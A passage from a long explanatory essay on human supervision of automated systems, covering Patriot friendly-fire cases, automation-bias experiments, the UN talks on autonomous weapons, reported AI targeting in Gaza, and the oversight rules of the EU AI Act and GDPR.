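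Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on the operators' vigilance, gives a different account of the last step. He says the officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that they should prepare. The officer did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. Hawley adds that radar interference had created a false track, and that the interceptor homed in on the jet because there was no missile there. If he is right, the second look that commanders had introduced failed because the person responsible for it didn't realise that his order would fire the weapon.

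These accidents were rare compared with the number of flights, but American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, and two were friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of fighting and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. A system that wrongly flagged one friendly flight in 10,000 would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

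### What changed afterwards

After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this made Patriot largely unusable in combat, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

The British inquiry led to recommendations that aircraft test their transponders with a controller after take-off, and that Tornados warn their crews of every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army added oversight to the firing process and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

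These measures did not solve the problem. When the Army tested upgraded software and a new coordination centre in 2006, Hawley found that friendly fire and the conditions that led to it were "still all-too-frequent". Ten years later, he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when operators met situations they hadn't trained for. He also thought training was still too short and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

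### A reviewer who does more harm than good

A supervisor can also make a good system worse. Suppose a computer makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A human reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct decisions. She fixes 6 errors and misses 4, but she also turns about 30 of the 990 correct decisions into errors, which raises the total from 10 to about 34.

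Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct decisions she overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

With her figures, the machine would have to be wrong in nearly 5% of cases before she helped. If it were wrong in only 1%, she would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6% of its correct decisions to help. This is a mathematical version of Bainbridge's irony, because the better the machine gets, the more careful its supervisor has to be.

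A supervisor who creates about five errors for each one she fixes is still worth having if each error she fixes would have done more than about five times as much harm as each one she creates. For example, a hospital may accept 30 unnecessary second examinations to find 6 missed tumours. Someone deciding whether to fire a missile has to weigh the harm of firing wrongly against the harm of failing to fire, and either could be greater.

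### Do people and AI do better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 measurements from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Adding AI tended to improve the result when people were better at the task, but adding people tended to make it worse when the AI was better, presumably because they didn't know when to overrule it. Combining the two also reduced performance most on tasks that involved choosing between given options, which is what most supervisors do, and looked more promising on creative tasks such as writing.

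This is strong evidence against assuming that a human reviewer improves a machine that is already better than people, but weaker evidence against human supervision in general, because the analysis covers average performance in experiments. People often want a supervisor mainly to prevent rare disasters, which few experiments could measure.

### Who follows advice, and when?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task similar to the Patriot crews', which was to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most of these rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. They were told whether the adviser had received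 "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. They did so more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. Knowledge of AI had a more complicated effect. Horowitz and Kahn measured each participant's background in AI on an index, b, from 0 to 1. When the advice came from an AI, the log-odds of a changed answer varied with b as

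1.289b − 1.547b².

People who knew a little about AI relied on it more than those who knew nothing or those who knew a lot. Reliance rose with knowledge of AI (b) until b was about 0.42, then fell. The effect was modest, since people at the peak changed their answers only about five percentage points more often than people at b = 0.

However, a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, little better than tossing a coin, so it was reasonable for them to listen to an adviser who had supposedly had extensive training. The rate of changed answers shows how much people relied on advice, but it doesn't by itself show whether they relied on it too much.

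Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed 14% of their answers and the civilians 23%. The cadets changed answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, perhaps because of their military education and lessons about AI.

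That may be right, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who are good at something have less reason to change their minds. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. And people doing an exercise on a screen don't fear that a missile will hit them.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

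When an AI explains its advice, people can become more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this in tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law-school entrance exam, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved participants' results, but its explanations did not improve them further.

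One reason people miss a machine's mistakes is that checking its explanation takes effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was difficult and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. A highlighted route can help because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, but a paragraph of plausible medical reasoning may not help a reader who lacks the medical knowledge to check it.

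Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that, for example, made people decide first or wait for the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. But people liked them least, which gives companies that want a popular product a reason not to use them.

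### Supervising chatbots and agents

Language models make a supervisor's work harder because their mistakes are usually well written. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training in AI, including how to assess its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free recommendations.

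The trial was small. It also compared bad advice with good advice rather than no advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. But it shows that even doctors with recent training did not reliably catch the errors.

AI agents carry out a series of actions by themselves, which gives people more points at which to intervene. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, and people could be involved at either stage. The agent worked well when its plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people also trusted plausible plans that were wrong. Having a person approve the plan therefore protects only weakly against mistakes if that person just checks that it sounds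 sensible.

### The moral crumple zone

When a supervisor fails to catch a mistake, people often blame the supervisor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

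A responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, can easily occur together with a moral crumple zone, where someone is blamed unfairly, since an organisation that can't find a culprit may blame whoever was at the controls.

The F/A-18 case came close to this. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Washington Post later quoted a Central Command spokeswoman saying no disciplinary action was warranted, and the pilot's father said he did not hold the operators responsible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also went unpunished. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)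 reports that investigators found no negligence.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian in time, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had left her alone to watch a car that usually drove itself, for hours at a time, so her lapse in attention was unsurprising.

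If a company can expect its supervisors to take the blame for a machine's mistakes, it has less reason to make sure they are able to catch those mistakes. This is part of why Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, criticises laws that rely on people to oversee algorithms.

### When does supervision work?

Human supervision of AI sometimes works well. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. The system with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, with hardly any more false alarms and 44% less reading. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it doesn't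 prove that the radiologists improved on it. But the radiologists were experts who had the time to look at each image themselves and could disagree with the AI.

The ability to look for oneself may be the most important of these. Two people who each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if the second person simply trusts the first. Staff at the Patriot batteries and their command centre thought they were confirming one another's reports, but they were repeating the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently.

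Independent checking could also make the imaginary reviewer's work useful. Suppose she can now only flag decisions, not overturn them, and a second person with more time studies the 36 or so she flags. If the second person judges 90% of these correctly, they will fix about 5 errors and create about 3. The total would fall from 10 errors to between 7 and 8, whereas the first reviewer alone raised it to 34.

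Supervisors need enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act, and how long that takes depends on the task. Other AI systems may help by drawing attention to the decisions most worth checking. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, having a person supervise the machine makes it look safer but adds little protection. Bainbridge thinks such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

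Training has to cover the machine's mistakes. Bainbridge suggests that operators run the process by hand briefly each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, operators should learn general strategies for solving problems as well as responses to known faults. Hawley recommends giving trainees difficult cases, so that they learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. He contrasts this with the "rote drills" that the Army's board of inquiry criticised. Such training is expensive, and Bainbridge points out that the most successful automated systems may need the most of it, because their operators get little practice in real emergencies.

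When errors are rare, people also need help staying alert. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures their staff examine, then tell them whether they noticed. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The airport method largely avoids this problem because staff know the false images are tests, not scanner faults.

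A supervisor who sees a mistake in time also needs the authority to refuse. Formal permission isn't enough if refusing will get them into trouble, or if their employer expects them to approve so many decisions an hour that they can't stop to question one. The Patriot crew was allowed to hold its fire, but its training and the organisation's habits encouraged it to shoot. An employer who wants supervisors to stop a machine must be willing to accept the delay, even when the machine turns out to have been right.

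## What human control do the rules on weapons require?

No treaty requires an army to give the people who supervise its automated weapons enough time, information or authority to stop them. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for another two years, but did not promise that the result would be binding. For now, the main limits come from the general law of war, or international humanitarian law, which applies to every weapon.

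### Which weapons count as autonomous?

An autonomous weapon selects targets and attacks them without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the weapon's users probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot chooses the target and fires.

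The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons whose targets a person has described in advance, for example as any tank in a certain valley.

Hours before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. The Patriot air-defence system would probably meet it even when operators authorise each shot, because it also has an automatic mode. In den Bosch distinguished a weapon sent against a particular formation that soldiers have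 identified from one that picks its own targets from a category, which is clearly within the definition.

### Three duties in the law of war

Anyone who plans an attack has three duties that require judgement. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets them out most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic principles.

- *Distinction*: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.
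- *Proportionality*: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated.
- *Precaution*: do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks along a road. Its sensors may be good at recognising tanks but bad at recognising when a crew is trying to surrender. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because whether it is acceptable to hit a tank parked beside a clinic depends partly on what the tank is about to do and how much that matters to the commander's plan. There is also no common unit for weighing patients' lives against military advantage, which is the problem Kozlovski raised about tracking.

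The commander can make this judgement before the launch, but only about the situation she knows. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that none arrives within t hours is e^(−t/2), which is 92% for ten minutes and 5% for six hours. A judgement that was sound at the launch may no longer hold six hours later. This is why most proposals for human control limit how long and how far a weapon may operate.

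### What should people control?

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, which make decisions by consensus. In 2023 they asked the group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years.

Its early drafts were stricter than the later ones. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that prohibited the use of weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The diplomats wrote "context-appropriate" where campaigners would have written "meaningful". By December 2025, the draft no longer had this prohibition. It stated that such judgement and control was "needed" to keep the weapons' use lawful, and listed measures that states "should" take.

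Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the United States would not accept even this. At the March 2026 session, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations thought this too weak. An officer who honestly trusted a bad weapon might well pass a good-faith test, even if nobody could control what the weapon did.

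In September the chair tried another wording, "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer describes "control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records why some states preferred it. Israel argued that "human judgment and control" suggested continuous human control over the weapon. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one type of control, alongside limits built into the weapon and its surroundings. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise control.

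The disagreement was partly about what people are supposed to control. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, and that it seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy.

The Red Cross also thinks the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. An air-defence system could comply if it fired only at incoming missiles, in an area and for a period that its commander had chosen. The Red Cross's view resembles what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say about the engineer who controls a weapon from a distance, and it is a better reading of the law than one that would require constant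 direct control.

### What happened to paragraph 36?

The group's draft report of July 2026 set out the requirement for human judgement and control in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists its components:

- *Chain of command*: responsible people oversee the weapon, so that a human can assess legal duties and ethical considerations.
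- *Limits on use*: these could cover the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks.
- *Mission parameters*: only a human can change the targets and the other terms of the mission.
- *Deactivation*: people can switch the weapon off or neutralise it.

The group officially adopted its report on 4 September, having stopped the clock and finished in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The text no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch also says it now covers only international humanitarian law. In den Bosch uses the slightly broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" in the United Nations'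 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later.

The rule on mission parameters was still in the text a few hours before the adoption. In the United Nations transcript from that evening, Türkiye says it understands the rule to allow anything a weapon does within parameters a human authorised beforehand, including protecting itself and navigating. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on use or the power to deactivate among the losses, which suggests that both survived in some form. It is less certain whether the limit on the number of attacks survived. In den Bosch had left it out of his suggestions that week, and the Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it.

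States also disagreed about whether a weapon must meet all these conditions. The Red Cross considered them a minimum for every autonomous weapon. It pointed out that they were already very general, since they did not specify how large an area or how long a period was acceptable. Canada regarded them as measures to choose from according to the circumstances. If Canada is right, a state could claim to control a weapon it cannot switch off, as long as it has taken other measures.

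The December draft included a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law, although states could keep a few for training and countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers saw this exception as a loophole. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed this paragraph too. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he did so because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

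### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

The final text also omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which would have required people to understand these weapons better. The references were in paragraph 39 of the July draft, but some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war. In den Bosch tried unsuccessfully to keep them by adding clarifications.

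The objection had some merit, since the July draft named the four qualities without defining them. In their ordinary technical senses, those terms would have required the following.

*Predictability* would have required users to know in advance what kinds of things the weapon would attack and in what conditions. They should know, for example, that it would not hit a tractor, even if they did not know which tank it would hit. Testers would have to try the weapon in varied and realistic conditions, including snow, smoke and enemy attempts to deceive it.

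*Reliability* is how consistently a weapon does what it should. A weapon that misses one tank in five may be quite predictable, because its users know the rate, but it isn't very reliable. A state would have had to decide what failure rate was acceptable and test the weapon enough to show that it met that rate.

*Traceability* would have required records that let investigators reconstruct an attack, including what the sensors detected, which software version was running, who set the mission and who approved it. It is narrower than the philosophers' tracing condition because the records could be complete even if nobody understood the weapon.

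*Explainability* would have required usable reasons for a particular attack. One such reason might be that the object had the shape and heat of a tank. This would probably have been the hardest requirement to meet for a weapon that uses a large neural network, since the stated reason may not be what caused it to fire.

The July draft separately prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. If a future agreement keeps that rule, it will cover much of what predictability and reliability would have added, because nobody can anticipate the effects of an erratic weapon. The other two losses seem more serious, because a commander might anticipate a weapon's effects well enough and still be unable to establish why it had hit an ambulance.

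In a smaller change, the revised draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's use and effects *can* be understood, because, as In den Bosch explained on 3 September, understanding itself was difficult to ensure. This requires manuals, tests and training, but nobody has to check whether a particular officer has learned from them.

### The November conference

The experts' text had no legal force and was a basis for further work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, open negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

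The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They deliberately avoided the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to it, according to the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention.

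The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" because the path to a binding instrument remained open. But the Red Cross, in a statement quoted by Anews, regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It reminded them that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October.

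Supporters of a treaty may not have to wait for consensus. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, cites Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties, currently 65, call a negotiating conference. In September, 70 parties supported negotiations, though some might hesitate to proceed against the wishes of the major powers. Another route is to negotiate outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty.

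### Would new rules add anything?

States that oppose a treaty argue that existing law is enough because it already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, whether a person or a computer aims the weapon. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could do less harm than others. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

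This position has some merit, since a precise weapon that doesn't panic or seek revenge could spare civilians, and a ban based on today's failures might remain after they are fixed. But if each state interprets a general duty for itself, the same weapon may be lawful for one army and unlawful for another. Austria warned of this at the same meeting and argued that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disagreements.

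The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes that states ban the autonomous weapons that are hardest to control and restrict the rest. The bans would cover unpredictable weapons and those that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Soldiers are at risk as well as civilians, because a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

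The remaining autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but by the afternoon it may be carrying children again. A tank is very unlikely to change in this way. The restriction would allow Singapore's air defences, because incoming missiles are military by nature.

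These two proposals are the best argument that a treaty would change something. The rest of the September text mostly applies duties that states already have, and even the Red Cross's version sets no figures for time or area. A ban on targeting people is much easier to apply than a duty to use "context-appropriate" judgement, because an inspector can examine what the software is looking for. Such a ban is also the main thing missing from the September text. Stop Killer Robots wants one too, and worries that diplomats' focus on legal compliance has drawn their attention away from the broader case for meaningful human control over the use of force.

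### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 has required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, though people often assume it does. The United States told the CCW in 2018 that no single level of human judgement was right for every situation. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that the directive's wording requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

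The directive also requires that developers test weapons in realistic conditions and that operators receive adequate training. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons if the military need is urgent.

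The American wording has one advantage over a simple demand for human control, because its test is whether people exercise judgement, which the soldier with the fire button does not do. But the department that wants the weapon also decides what level of judgement is appropriate. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress or any other country.

### Reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza

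The war in Gaza raised a problem that the September text does not cover. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said that he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. According to Abraham, the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

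The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The officers' account is hard to check because they are anonymous, and the army has not published records that would confirm its version.

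If the officer's account is accurate, his check could catch the computer's mistake when it marked a woman, but not when it marked a male civilian. He had more information than the soldier with the fire button, but hardly any about whether the person was a militant. Such an approval would be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If the army's account is accurate, analysts did the kind of independent checking that works best against automation bias. Records of how long each review took, what evidence the analysts consulted and how many targets they rejected would help to show which account is more accurate.

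On either account, the September text would not apply. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, and both sides say that people approved the targets in Gaza. An army could therefore avoid the new rules by having someone approve, however quickly, each target that a computer suggests. The general law of war would still apply, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

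### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to set a limit on autonomous weapons that the law did not. Its terms prohibit the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressed the company to change these terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

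His objection was about what the technology could do at the time. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, and offered to help the department with research to make them more reliable. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it did not want to develop weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let a supplier dictate its decisions.

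The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a few hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Varella describes the reported wording as barring OpenAI's systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause may exclude very little, because the department's main policy on these weapons requires appropriate human judgement and does not use the word "control". Meanwhile, the armed forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran.

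The department had a point about who should decide, since most people would not want a contractor's terms of service to determine how a democracy defends itself, and a company could later remove even a good restriction. Five academics whom Varella cites, among them Jessica Dorsey and Elke Schwarz, also think that companies should not make the final decision, but they conclude that the legal standards should be much higher. The dispute would have mattered less if a law had specified what human control requires, because both sides could have referred to it.

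### Nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and had no means of verification, but it was notable because the two governments had agreed on very little about nuclear weapons or military AI.

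The agreement was probably possible because neither side had to give up much. Neither president is likely to want a computer to start a nuclear war, whereas a military that gives up autonomous air defences may lose ships. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the systems that warn a president of an attack, although a leader with a few minutes to respond may depend on them completely. In a 2022 policy review, the United States had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

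The difference could be important. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite warning system to report incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. His job was to assess the warning, and others would have decided whether to fire. The 2024 statement would therefore allow either country to replace an officer in his position with a computer.

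## What do civilian laws and company policies require?

The most detailed legal rules on human control apply to civilian AI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists what a supervisor of many civilian systems must be able to understand, override and stop. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

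The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a hospital buys a program that reads scans, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those for hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure.

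### What must a supervisor be able to do?

The main rule on oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
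- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or not use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The last few words matter. A traffic-control system that left every light green when someone pressed the button would not comply.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Patriot batteries lacked this kind of independent check. However, governments can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can do a lot of harm.

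Supervisors learn about a system's limits from its instructions. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to state how accurate the system was in tests, what could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. A comparable rule for aircraft would have made it hard for Boeing to leave MCAS out of the 737 MAX's flight manual.

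These articles mostly require people to understand a system's behaviour and limits, not its mechanism. The instructions must describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't ban black boxes, whereas Rudin's rule often would.

Under Article 26, the deployer must also choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A separate rule required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 2026, it has only required them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

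### When do the rules start?

No provider has to comply with Articles 13 and 14 yet. The articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. The date was moved mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

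A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore still be using a non-compliant hiring program in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. For other systems, the exemption gives providers a reason to sell early and avoid major improvements, including to oversight.

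### A hiring tool

Suppose that in 2028 a company starts selling a program that scores each job application from 0 to 100. An employer uses it to cut 2,000 applications to 100, and a recruiter chooses 20 of the remaining applicants for interviews.

To comply, the provider might explain in the instructions that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing the job well, and warn that the program underrates people who have taken career breaks. To reduce automation bias, the screen could show the recruiter each application before its score. She would be able to restore anyone the program had excluded, or stop using it and read the applications herself. Her employer would train her and give her the authority to disagree with the program.

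Even with all of this in place, the recruiter might catch almost none of the program's mistakes. The worst mistakes are excluding good applicants, whom she will find only if she looks among the 1,900 it excluded. If she has one eight-hour day to check all 2,000 applications, she has about 14 seconds for each. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Ben Green says that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

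A hiring experiment gives more reason for doubt. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates. Without AI, or with a racially unbiased AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they also favoured it in up to 90% of cases.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. The provider of a hiring tool can warn a recruiter about the bias, but it doesn't decide how many applications she has to read in an hour. A court would also find it hard to establish whether someone "remained aware" of a bias, and people can still have a bias they are aware of.

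The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a difficult choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which are expensive and may have to be repeated in each setting. For example, a checklist would confirm that the recruiter has an override button, but it would take an experiment to show whether she uses it well.

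The employer could, for instance, secretly add 50 strong applications that the program is known to underrate. If the recruiter restored 30 of them, she would probably catch about 46% to 72% of such mistakes in the long run. The employer would also have to count how many weak applicants she restored and compare her choices with those of the program alone. The test would still cover only mistakes someone had anticipated. The employer can't easily discover others, because it never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

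### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

A rejected applicant already has some rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

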